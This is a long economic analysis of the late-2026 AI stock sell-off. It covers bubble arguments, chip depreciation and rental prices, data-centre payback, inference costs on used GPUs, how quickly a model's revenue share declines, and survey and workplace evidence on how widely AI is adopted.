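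Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributed, but the timing and spread of the losses offer limited evidence. On 8 November, the day news broke of an investigation by Nvidia's board, Hernandez was already writing about a $2.5 trillion sell-off, so the scandal can't explain the early losses. Trouble at Nvidia alone also doesn't easily explain why Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all fell sharply in the week to 20 November. More expensive credit and doubts about spending fit this pattern better.

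### A deflating bubble, or a fall in sound shares?

Baker, an economist who had wanted the bubble to burst sooner, welcomed the sell-off. He argues that a bubble misdirects money, much as a bad central planner would, and that the eventual damage grows the longer it lasts. He thinks the industry relied on questionable financing deals arranged by Huang, which Nvidia's next chief executive may be unwilling or unable to continue. He expects prices to fall much further, though he allows for a partial recovery. He also accepts that the losses will hurt people who never chose to bet on AI, such as members of pension funds.

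Part of Baker's argument was that the hyperscalers might escape serious harm, because cancelling their building plans would probably save them money. If investors had agreed, those companies' shares should have held their value. Instead the shares fell that week, and Baker concedes that this undermines the idea.

Alternatively, the companies may have remained sound while only their prices changed. Vamvakidis and Wu describe the earnings growth of the companies driving the boom as exceptional, and Nvidia was still reporting more demand than it could easily meet. In 2000, by contrast, many of the companies whose shares collapsed had hardly any profits. Sarkar and Wells did not find explosive growth in the Nasdaq, which is also consistent with a market that had risen a long way for ordinary reasons.

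This reading depends heavily on Nvidia, whose earnings are unusually poor evidence of whether data-centre builders will earn back what they spend. About 92% of its revenue in that record quarter came from data centres, so its results mainly show what builders are spending now. Wang and Chen warn that customers may order twice as much as they need during a shortage, which produces sales that vanish once supply improves. The orders WorldCom received from internet providers misled people in much the same way. In Greenwood and colleagues' data, fast-growing sales did not protect American industries from crashing.

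Baker's reading is also incomplete, because he doesn't estimate what the shares should be worth, and a large fall doesn't show that the earlier price was unreasonable. The recovery in Anthropic's shares is equally weak evidence against his reading, since prices often rise temporarily during a long decline. Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the Bank still considered share prices "stretched" on some measures after the falls. The market data make a bubble in parts of the industry plausible, but they don't show how large it is or whether it began to collapse in the autumn.

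### Why this was not yet a crash in investment

Greenwood and colleagues define a crash as a 40% fall. Nvidia's shares met that standard, but the Nasdaq fell far less. A crash in the fuller sense also requires a sharp, lasting fall in new investment, and there was no sign of that by early December. Nvidia had raised its forecast, and on 26 November the Bank of England expected AI companies to need even more finance in 2027 and to seek it in riskier parts of the credit market.

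Anthropic's listing is the clearest evidence that money was still available. Investors put about $81 billion into the company in the middle of the sell-off, whereas no internet company went public in the last quarter of 2000.

A company loses no cash when its share price falls, because investors are trading the shares among themselves. But if the company then needs more money, it must sell a larger stake to raise the same sum, and lenders may charge more interest because there is less equity to absorb losses before their loans do.

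Oracle had already reached this stage. Unlike the other hyperscalers, it has no hugely profitable older business to pay for its data centres, and Baker reports that its bonds were trading at junk-debt yields. A company that borrowed the full $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre would pay about $2.3 billion a year at 6% interest and about $3.4 billion at 9%. The difference is more than Epoch AI's estimate of what the site costs to operate and could be enough to stop the project.

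If investment crashes, companies like Oracle and CoreWeave will probably cut back first. The crash would take time to show. Investors' commitments to internet venture funds did not fall to 2% of their peak until the third quarter of 2001, about a year and a half after the Nasdaq began to fall.

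## What chips, data centres and trained models would be worth after a crash

If investment crashes and a neocloud fails, its creditors will take over its chips, buildings and power contracts. If a lab fails, someone will acquire its trained models. How much users notice depends on how long these assets keep working and whether they earn more than they cost to run.

Company accounts are of little help in judging what chips would be worth after a crash, because the depreciation rate they use can differ widely from economic depreciation, which is the fall in what an asset can earn or be sold for as it ages. Microsoft, Alphabet and CoreWeave spread the cost of their servers over six years, Meta over five and a half, and Amazon over five for part of its fleet, according to filings collected in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026). Azhar and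 Warren's estimate of about three years covers only the most advanced work, and a chip can do simpler work for much longer.

### Failure and obsolescence

Chips seldom wear out before their owners retire them. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) lists three older Nvidia chips that large cloud companies withdrew after about seven, eight and nine years, though all three still worked.

Engineers at Delta, an American research supercomputer, replaced 0.36% of its A100 chips a year and 0.82% of its newer H100s. The H100 rate rests on only two replacements in five months, so it could easily be off by a factor of two or three. The often-quoted failure rate of 9% a year is based on interruptions, not replacements, while Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips. Meta reported that faulty chips or their memory stopped the work 220 times in 54 days, but most memory errors clear after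 a restart.

Obsolescence is the bigger threat. A working chip becomes obsolete when newer ones do the same job with so much less electricity and space that nobody wants the old one. Software can also make a chip obsolete. In August 2025, Nvidia dropped support for the V100's generation of chips from new versions of CUDA, the software that most AI programs use to run on Nvidia chips.

A crash could slow the obsolescence of chips, because new chips displace old ones only when someone can afford to buy them, but it would not slow physical wear.

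### Running a language model on $60 chips

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected second-hand prices and built a working cluster entirely from used parts, which they call a DumpsterCluster. A V100 launched at $10,000 in May 2018 and sold for about $60 in March 2026. The 40-gigabyte version of the A100 launched at $12,000 in May 2020 and sold for $1,900.

They fitted a curve to these prices and found that chips lose value faster as they age. Extended by a year, the curve would put the A100 below $300 in March 2027. This projection is uncertain because it relies on a few eBay prices, all from at least three years after launch. Asking prices also vary widely. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) found the same A100 offered for about $2,000 to $7,800.

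The cluster that Cao and colleagues used has 128 V100 chips and cost about $32,000 in 2024, roughly the price of one new H100. By March 2026 the same parts would have cost $22,000. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, is far too large for a V100's 16 gigabytes of memory. They therefore split the model into as many as 80 stages and gave each chip one stage, as on an assembly line. Ordinary processors passed the results between stages so that the V100s could keep calculating.

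The cluster served real requests for a year. It had 58 incidents, of which 50 needed only a reset. The other eight needed new parts, but only one of those was a V100.

Cao and colleagues don't recommend such a cluster for training. Training needs faster links between chips, and one failure can undo work from a run that lasts weeks. Old chips could therefore keep existing models available but would be poorly suited to training new ones.

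### What old chips earn

In December 2025, Mihir Kshirsagar argued in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* that the second-hand market was too weak to justify depreciating chips over six years. There were too few buyers for the number of chips that data centres would discard, and Nvidia releases a better generation every 12 to 18 months. Where electricity supply limits a data centre, an old chip also uses power that a new one could use to earn several times as much. The fall in the H100's rental price, from over $8 an hour to about $2, seemed to support his argument.

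Rents then rose. The table combines different measures, so only large changes mean much.

| Date | A100, per hour | H100, per hour | B200, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $1.35 | $2.10 | – |
| March 2026 | – | $2.35 (one-year contract) | $2.31 |
| Late April 2026 | – | – | $4.95 |
| October 2026 | $1.35–$1.38 (list price) | $2.74 | – |
| 28 November 2026 | – | – | $9.52 |

The December figures come from Kshirsagar. The H100's contract rent comes from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and its October rent from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Mills (2026) gives the A100's October list price in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*. The first two rents for the B200, a newer chip than the H100, come from Tunguz (2026), and the last from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

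SemiAnalysis, which sells data on this market and helps arrange rentals, also found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they agreed two or three years earlier. CoreWeave has rented out A100 chips dating from 2020 on contracts running into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. In October 2026, B200s were reselling for 158% of their original price, according to figures in HardverFokusz.hu's *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026).

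The autumn sell-off had not spread to chip rents by late November. Rents for Nvidia's B200 rose 4.7% in the week to 28 November, even though the company's shares had recently been down by nearly half. Rents for the B300, the next model up, did fall 5.7% that week.

Kshirsagar was therefore wrong about 2026, but his prediction might still hold in a crash. Today's rents reflect a shortage, and many customers are labs that depend on investors. If those labs cut back, owners would have to compete for the remaining customers.

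Rents could fall a long way before owners switched their chips off. Nvidia rates the larger A100 at 400 watts. Doubling that to allow for the rest of the server, then adding 50% for cooling, gives 1.2 kilowatts. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the American industrial price that Cao and colleagues use, electricity costs about $0.14 an hour, so an hourly rent of $1.35 could fall by almost 90% and still cover it. On the same assumptions, an H100 renting for $2.10 an hour used about $0.25 of electricity, which casts doubt on Kshirsagar's claim that renters in December 2025 were paying for little more than running costs.

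The second-hand price of a bare chip is also a poor guide to what an installed one is worth. A used A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory costs about $5,800, while an A100 rented out all year at $1.35 an hour earns about $11,800. The buyer of a bare chip still has to find a server, a building with power, and customers.

*The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) adds that owners rarely move racks after installing them. Loan agreements at CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale also bar the companies from selling their servers in the normal course of business. After a default, lenders would probably do better to sell a running data centre than to flood the market by selling its chips separately.

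### Can a data centre pay for itself in a year?

The best evidence that new data centres recover their cost quickly comes from *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga. They studied a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which costs $3 million, or $4.5 million with its share of the land, building, electrical equipment and cooling. Running it costs about $190,000 a year, including $105,000 for electricity. In October 2025, cloud companies' list prices for renting such a rack ranged from $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. At the lowest price, the owner would recover the $4.5 million in about eight months. Carpinelli and colleagues put the payback period at around a year, to allow for costs they could not measure.

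They acknowledge the calculation's limits. It assumes that customers rent every chip all the time at the full list price. It ignores the discounts that large customers get on long contracts, the time chips are idle or broken, and the cost of staff and cloud software. It also leaves out some extra income, such as storage charges.

The assumed rent matters most. The table below keeps the same costs but changes the rent, using the B200 rents above as a rough stand-in for those of the closely related GB200.

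| Rent per chip per hour | Payback if always rented | Payback if rented 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $10.50 (lowest list price, October 2025) | 0.7 years | 1.0 years |
| $9.52 (November 2026) | 0.8 years | 1.1 years |
| $4.95 (April 2026) | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
| $2.31 (March 2026) | 3.6 years | 5.4 years |

An owner who wants an 8% annual return from equipment that lasts five years needs to charge about $2.09 per chip per hour if every chip is rented, or $2.98 if 70% are. At the rents of March 2026, the data centre would have made a poor return unless it was almost always full. At November's rents, the same data centre looked like an excellent investment.

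Hardware has also become more expensive. Carpinelli and colleagues' figures imply about $42,000 per chip for the rack, whereas Cao and colleagues were quoted $75,000 per chip for a complete B200 system. SemiAnalysis reports that memory prices rose steeply in early 2026 and that server makers raised their prices even more.

Quick payback is therefore evidence against the overinvestment claim, but mainly for data centres that opened early in the shortage. If a crash comes in 2028, a centre that opened in 2025 may already have earned back its cost. One that opens in late 2027, with expensive chips and a loan based on rents of $9 an hour, could lose most of its investors' money. Long contracts offer some protection, but only while the tenant can pay.

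Even the unlucky centre would probably stay open. A running cost of $190,000 a year is about $0.30 per chip per hour, so rents could fall by 97% from their November level before closing the centre would save money.

### The cost of a million tokens on used chips

Cory Doctorow and others have objected that electricity alone would make large models too expensive to keep running after the investors' money is gone. The prices of used chips, together with Cao and colleagues' speed tests, make it possible to check this for Llama 3.1 70B. A paper on the cost of inference, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), provides a formula for the hourly cost of hardware:

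hourly cost = price ÷ hours of life + yearly maintenance ÷ 8,760 + kilowatts × cooling factor × electricity price

A year has 8,760 hours. Dividing the hourly cost by the millions of tokens produced in an hour gives the cost per million tokens.

The table below assumes that the used equipment lasts three more years, that maintenance costs 3% of its price each year, and that electricity costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. It also assumes that the rest of each server uses as much power as the chips, and that cooling adds half as much again. The used prices for A100s and H100s cover only the chips, so the table doubles them to allow for the servers. The speeds are from a test with short questions and long answers.

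| | 128 V100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used equipment | $22,000 | $92,800 | $296,000 |
| Tokens per second | 2,536 | 5,366 | 10,372 |
| Total power | 115 kW | 9.6 kW | 16.8 kW |
| Electricity per million tokens | $1.51 | $0.06 | $0.05 |
| Equipment and maintenance per million tokens | $0.10 | $0.20 | $0.33 |
| Total per million tokens | $1.61 | $0.26 | $0.38 |

Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, charges $0.88 per million tokens for a model of this size. On A100s, electricity accounts for about 7% of that price. Electricity would have to cost about $1.77 per kilowatt-hour, fifteen times the American industrial price, for the power bill alone to equal $0.88 per million tokens.

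The objection is much stronger for V100s, whose electricity alone costs more than Together AI charges. Cao and colleagues estimate that electricity costs only about $0.12 per million tokens in the United States, but their figure implies that each V100 draws around 70 watts, while Nvidia rates the chip at up to 300. The true cost is probably between their estimate and the table's $1.51. At 5.56 cents per kilowatt-hour, the Chinese industrial price they cite, the table's figure would fall to about $0.70, so V100s might still be useful where power is cheap.

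The totals leave out staff, rent for the building and idle time, and they assume a steady stream of simultaneous requests. Someone running the model for a single user would pay far more per token. Chip rental prices are a useful check, because a data centre's owner has to cover most of these other costs from what it charges customers. Eight A100s at Mills's higher list price cost $11.04 an hour, or about $0.57 per million tokens. A company selling tokens at $0.88 per million would break even if it kept the rented chips busy about 65% of the time.

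Frontier models are harder to judge because their developers don't publish how much computing each token takes. A model that needed ten times as much as Llama 3.1 70B would use roughly $0.60 of electricity per million tokens on A100s. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis was paying about $5 per million tokens on average for its own AI use. The cost of electricity is therefore unlikely to shut such a model down. Memory could be a bigger problem, since SemiAnalysis notes that the largest models run best on the newest systems, which link dozens of chips together.

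Open-weight models set a minimum for what would survive a crash. Even if every lab failed, anyone with eight used A100s could still offer a model as good as Llama 3.1 70B for less than a dollar per million tokens. Today's best models are much better, however, and many customers who rely on them would find Llama 3.1 70B a poor replacement.

### Why a trained model loses value

A model's files do not wear out, but the income from them disappears much faster than the income from chips. Zhang and colleagues measured this with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy tokens from nearly every major lab and switch models by changing one line of text. From February 2024 to October 2026, they tracked each model version's price and weekly tokens, which together give its share of revenue, and its scores on independent tests.

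A typical frontier model version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer versions from rival developers took about four-fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on the method. Price cuts accounted for almost none of the loss.

Their demand model explains the pattern. Each buyer compares the available models on capability and price, with some allowance for personal taste. For models that cost the same and are otherwise alike:

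share of model i = e^(θ × capability of i) ÷ the sum of e^(θ × capability) over all models

Capability is measured in standard deviations across the models on sale, and θ (theta), which measures how strongly buyers respond to it, is about 2.74. Suppose two equally good models each have half the market. If one improves by one standard deviation, its appeal is multiplied by e^2.74, or about 15, and the other model's share falls from 50% to about 6%, even though it still gives the same answers.

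The yearly rate at which a version loses share is then:

rate of loss = θ × (1 − its own share) × yearly improvement of its rivals

With rivals improving by about 1.03 standard deviations a year, a model version's share declines exponentially at a rate of 2.78 a year, which leaves it with e^−2.78, or about 6%, of its original share after a year. If every company selling closed models stopped improving them but open-weight models continued to advance, the rate would fall to about 0.53, and a version would keep nearly 60% of its share after a year. If no models improved, the rate would be zero.

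This is a prediction, because nobody has yet seen frontier models stop improving. Zhang and colleagues found only 310 four-week periods in which a version faced no comparable new rival, and versions lost share almost as quickly in those periods as after a rival's release. They consider such periods too rare to settle the question. Slow switching may explain some of the losses. They estimate that half of the adjustment to a new release takes about five and a half weeks, so customers could still have been moving to earlier rivals during those four weeks. A longer pause would be a much better test.

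Comparisons between uses give the theory stronger support. Capability matters most to buyers in programming, where a frontier version loses half its share in nine weeks. The same loss takes 29 weeks in role-play, and the researchers found no decline in translation during the first year. People who already have a model that translates well enough seem to have little reason to replace it. Across twelve uses, the formula predicted the average rate of loss well.

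The 96% is also a loss of market share, not of dollars. OpenRouter's market grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year was earning only 8% less than at the start. When the researchers instead counted versions as frontier if they were among the best of that week's new arrivals, their earnings fell 39%. After a crash, the market would probably stall or shrink, but each version would probably keep its share for longer.

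To see the second effect alone, assume that the market stays the same size and discount future income at 10% a year. At the measured rate of loss, a version's future revenue is worth about 0.4 years of its revenue shortly after launch. At a rate of 0.53 it would be worth:

1 ÷ (0.10 + 0.53) ≈ 1.6 years

If the closed-model developers paused, each dollar of a version's current revenue would be worth about four times as much to whoever owned that version. A new owner might not collect all of that, because hosts of similar models would compete mainly on price.

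OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than most. Large companies that have tested a model and built it into their systems probably switch more slowly, and Zhang and colleagues had no data on them. Consumer chatbots may switch faster, because developers usually move all users to a new model when it comes out.

Developers now withdraw a model version about 16 months after release, long after most customers have stopped using it. A lab in administration with no newer model to sell would have strong reason to keep its last one running, but customers would have to trust that someone would do so. If the model were open-weight, they could keep using it by moving to another host.

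### What outlasts the chips

About a third of Carpinelli and colleagues' $4.5 million figure covers things other than the server rack. Electrical systems account for 12% of the total, cooling 8%, the building 5% and land 3%. Someone who buys an empty data centre therefore still has to spend about two-thirds of the cost of a new one to fill it with current chips.

A data centre's grid connection may be worth more than its building. Developers who can't get a connection soon enough generate their own power from gas. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates that this costs about 14 cents per kilowatt-hour at a site with 500,000 chips and about 21 cents at a smaller one. At a one-gigawatt site, that would add roughly $200 million to $770 million a year compared with buying grid power at 12 cents. A connection would lose some of this value if a crash ended the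 rush for power, though moratoriums on new data centres would help preserve it.

AI data centres could also host ordinary cloud services such as websites and databases, which probably still bring in most of the cloud companies' revenue. Those services need much less power and cooling per rack, so they would leave expensive power and cooling equipment underused and bring in less money for the space. Scientific computing is a closer match, but research budgets are small compared with what AI companies spend. A manufacturer might want the land and the grid connection but would have little use for the rest.

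Skilled people are harder to value because they can leave on the day their employer fails. Zhang and colleagues estimate how quickly know-how loses its advantage by measuring how fast rivals catch up after a lab's release takes the lead. The lead shrinks by about 40% to 50% a year, much more slowly than a single version loses its share of revenue. The team can use what it has learned in the next model, but only if someone pays to build it.

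Keeping existing models running takes fewer people. The expert systems of the 1980s often fell out of use when their maintainers left, because each company needed its own maintainers. Cao and colleagues had to write their own software to get good speeds from V100s and diagnose faults without the manufacturer's support. Yet their paper has only six authors, and the cluster they describe ran for a year.

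## Surveys and studies of language models in everyday tools

A crash could leave behind language models that are cheap to run, but they will stay in use only if people still want them. That depends less on how many people use the models than on how much those users rely on them. A company that has rebuilt its customer service around a language model would find it much harder to give up than someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe.

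### How many people and firms use AI

The main official measure of AI use by businesses in the United States is a Census Bureau survey. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the Bureau sends the survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. It then broadened the question to "any of its business functions".

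In *AI and Employment*, Tabarrok (2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses answered yes to the narrower question in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the share answering yes to the broader question rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. At that pace, half of American businesses would be using AI by late 2029, though adoption seldom rises at a constant rate.

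Other surveys give very different figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three from late 2025, and *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) explains why their results range from 18% to 78%. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) makes a similar comparison that includes a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and payment data from the corporate card provider Ramp. The table also draws on the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, an international survey of executives in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), and household data from *How many Americans are using AI* (USAFacts, 2026). The latest Ramp figure comes from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

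| Measure | What counts as use | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, all US businesses | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | To 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Census, businesses with 250 or more staff | Same (average of six surveys) | To 4 October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Census, weighted by employment | AI in a business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Ramp, over 85,000 US customers | Any payment for an AI product that month | October 2026 | 56.8% |
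| Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | The firm actively uses AI | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| Atlanta Fed survey of US firms, weighted by headcount | The firm uses AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| McKinsey, 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, US workers | Generative AI used for their own job | November 2025 | 41% |
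| Census household survey, US adults | Anyone in the household used AI in the past two months | June 2025 | 57% |

Part of the gap comes from counting firms rather than people. Suppose 90 of 100 firms have five employees each and the other ten have 500 each. If 15% of the small firms and 60% of the large ones use AI, about 20% of the firms use it, but those firms employ 56% of the workers.

This can't be the whole explanation, because weighting the Census results by employment raises them only from 18% to 32%, still far below the Atlanta Fed's 78%. The choice of respondents probably matters too. Of McKinsey's respondents, 36% work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, and Ramp's customers are unusually keen on technology. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) nevertheless presents Ramp's data as showing that more than half of "all businesses"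 pay for AI. Payment data also miss free use and count subscriptions that nobody uses.

Of these measures, the Census business survey is the best guide to how many American firms use AI, and the worker survey to how many people use it in their jobs. Both cover more than language models. The Census question gave machine learning and voice recognition as examples, so some firms may have reported technology older than ChatGPT.

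Most people who use AI at work use it for only a small part of the week. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* cites an estimate that in August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. More than two-thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI regularly, for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Use has grown since then, but no comparable figure exists for late 2026.

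### What the companies' own records show

OpenAI counted about 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025, 800 million in October and 900 million in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*. On 3 November, ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) summarised an interview in which an OpenAI product lead put the figure at 1.2 billion, up 200 million in two months.

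These records cover far more people than any survey, but the company chooses what to publish. Counts of weekly users also don't distinguish someone who asks one question from someone who asks a thousand. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* found that ChatGPT's web traffic grew only about 1.5-fold in the year to November 2025, while weekly users roughly tripled. The difference may be due to people moving from the website to the phone app, which web traffic data don't cover.

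OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which covers only individual plans, reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task the longer they have it. An earlier study of message logs by OpenAI researchers and outside economists, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. This mostly personal use may help explain how ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, could grow so quickly while firms' productivity barely changed.

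### Chatbots, built-in features and redesigned work

Some people add a chatbot to their routine as a new tool. Others use a language model inside software they already have, such as an email program with a button that summarises threads. A third form of integration is when an organisation changes who does what because a language model is available.

The gradual integration claim is mainly about the second form, which is the hardest to measure because people may not notice it. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, reported in October that Google had built new AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, into its Workspace office software. An employee who uses one to draft a reply might not describe it as using AI. Surveys of AI use probably miss much of this use, and would miss more as integration succeeds.

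In search, some people seem to be replacing an ordinary tool with a chatbot instead of waiting for the chatbot to become part of the tool. OpenAI says that people now make about a fifth as many search-like requests in ChatGPT as searches on Google. This comparison favors ChatGPT, because OpenAI counts every question that makes ChatGPT look something up on the web.

Redesigned work is much rarer. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp classified by department. Customer service teams' share had risen from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, possibly because companies were using language models to answer customers. Most other departments spent little.

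Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, compared weekday and weekend token use to look for software that works without people. If AI agents worked around the clock, about 14% of a week's tokens would fall on Sunday. The actual share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of ordinary card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use.

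This is good evidence against the idea that businesses already run on unattended agents. It is weaker evidence about whether work has been redesigned, because an agent that answers customers will be busiest when customers are awake. Start-ups also dominated early use, and ordinary offices may since have joined them, which would lower Sunday's share of use even if the start-ups' agents ran continuously.

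### A coding assistant's progress

Programmers have gone through all three forms of integration within a few years. In early 2023, many pasted a problem into ChatGPT and copied the answer back into their code. Cursor, a code editor that the start-up Anysphere released that year, made this copying unnecessary. It looked like the editor programmers already used, but it suggested the next few lines as they typed and could answer questions about the whole project.

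By late 2024 Cursor had an agent mode. A programmer could describe a change, and the software would find the relevant files, edit them, run the program and try to fix any errors. In 2025 Anysphere added agents that worked on remote computers while the programmer did something else. These agents submitted their work as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it is added to the product.

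At that point the programmer's job starts to change from writing code to specifying and checking it. Even after buying Cursor, the team may need more reviewers and better automated tests, and it has to decide who is responsible for mistakes in code that nobody wrote by hand.

Ramp (2026) reported in April that Cursor, a coding tool that runs mostly on other companies' models, had increased its annual revenue from $1 million to $2 billion in 26 months. But language models are unusually easy to adopt for coding, because programmers are comfortable with new software, their work is already text, and a computer can check much of the result in seconds. Hospitals and law firms have few of these advantages.

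### Why factories took decades to use electric motors well

Economic historians have seen a similar gap between buying a technology and reorganising around it. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David examined why electricity took so long to raise productivity in American factories. Thomas Edison opened a commercial power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power by 1899 and reached about half only around 1920.

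A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts along the ceilings. Leather belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Factories were several storeys high to keep the shafts short, and owners placed machines according to how much power each one needed. If a belt broke or a shaft needed repair, whole departments might stop.

The first factory owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then build cheaper single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and switch one off without stopping the others.

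That required a new building, and an owner whose old factory still made money had little reason to knock it down. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and engineers had to learn how to design the new factories. Manufacturing productivity then accelerated sharply in the 1920s. David calculated that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of that acceleration.

A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps every form, meeting and approval as before is like the factory owner who kept the shafts. We can't predict from this comparison how long the delay will be. Changing a software team's routine costs much less than building a new factory, and Cursor's customers needed no new building. But a factory owner could see where a shaft was wasting power, whereas much office work follows no written procedure and may depend on the judgement of a few people.

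### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why reorganising can make productivity appear to fall before it rises. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of services a year. If ten of them spend a year working out new procedures for using a language model and training their colleagues, output falls to $9 million and measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten have produced something valuable, but neither the firm's accounts nor the national statistics record it as an investment.

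The next year all 100 employees go back to their ordinary work and produce $10.8 million with the new procedures. Measured productivity is 20% higher than in the bad year and 8% higher than at the start. The improvement seems to have come from the technology without any investment, because nobody recorded the procedures as capital. On a chart, the dip and the later rise look like a J.

For a whole economy, the relationship is approximately:

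measured productivity growth = true growth − a × (i − y) + b × (k − x)

Here a is unrecorded investment, such as new procedures, as a share of all output, and b is the share of income that comes from the unrecorded capital it creates. Unrecorded investment grows at rate i, recorded output at y, unrecorded capital at k and recorded inputs such as labour and machines at x. Early on, i is very high and b is close to zero, so measured growth is too low. Later, i falls while the unrecorded capital is still growing and earning income, so measured growth is too high.

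If unrecorded investment is 4% of output and grows 50% a year while recorded output grows 2%, measured growth is about 1.9 percentage points too low (0.04 × 48). If, in a later year, unrecorded investment grows no faster than other output, while unrecorded capital provides 8% of income and grows 11 percentage points faster than other inputs, measured growth is about 0.9 points too high (0.08 × 11).

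Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017, once they adjusted for the unrecorded investments that accompanied computers and software. They inferred the size of those investments from share prices, reasoning that investors pay more for a company with valuable unrecorded capital. This method would work poorly for AI companies during a bubble, because it would count the inflated part of their share prices as capital.

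The J-curve fits the executive survey well. Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years, yet on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. But a firm at the bottom of a J-curve looks the same as a firm that has wasted its money. The theory would be more credible if the firms that reorganised earliest also saw gains earliest, and less so if those firms still had no gains several years later.

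It also suggests that the effect of a crash would depend on its timing. Firms that have finished reorganising would have a strong reason to keep paying for language models. Firms halfway through would have borne much of the cost for little benefit so far, so a finance director looking for savings might well cancel the project.

### What happened in workplaces

Coding offers the most detailed evidence of how language models affect output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output using AI. Pull requests per developer doubled. The share that the company later reversed did not rise, so the extra code was probably not much worse than earlier code.

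The study shows that a determined company can get far more code from the same people, but not that the company's products improved twice as fast. Developers under orders to double their output may split one change into two or work on less important features. The study covers one company with unusually forceful management, so other firms should not expect the same result. Its title points to the next obstacle, which is that colleagues still have to check what the AI has written.

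In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the highest figure, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of that extra work may have improved the releases. The finding resembles the first stage of factory electrification, when one part of the process became faster and the rest stayed the same.

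The best-known evidence of failure is *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences.

The 95% failure figure covers AI tools built for specific tasks, and it counts organisations that never tried one as failures. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had tried one, and 5% had put one into use with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. About one in four of those that tried one therefore succeeded. For general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same report put successful adoption at about 40%.

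The sample was also small and far from random, and the measure of success relied partly on what people told interviewers. Gains that appeared after the research ended would not count, although the J-curve implies that many gains arrive late. Project NANDA develops technology for connecting AI agents, and the report recommends similar tools, so the project had a stake in the report's conclusions.

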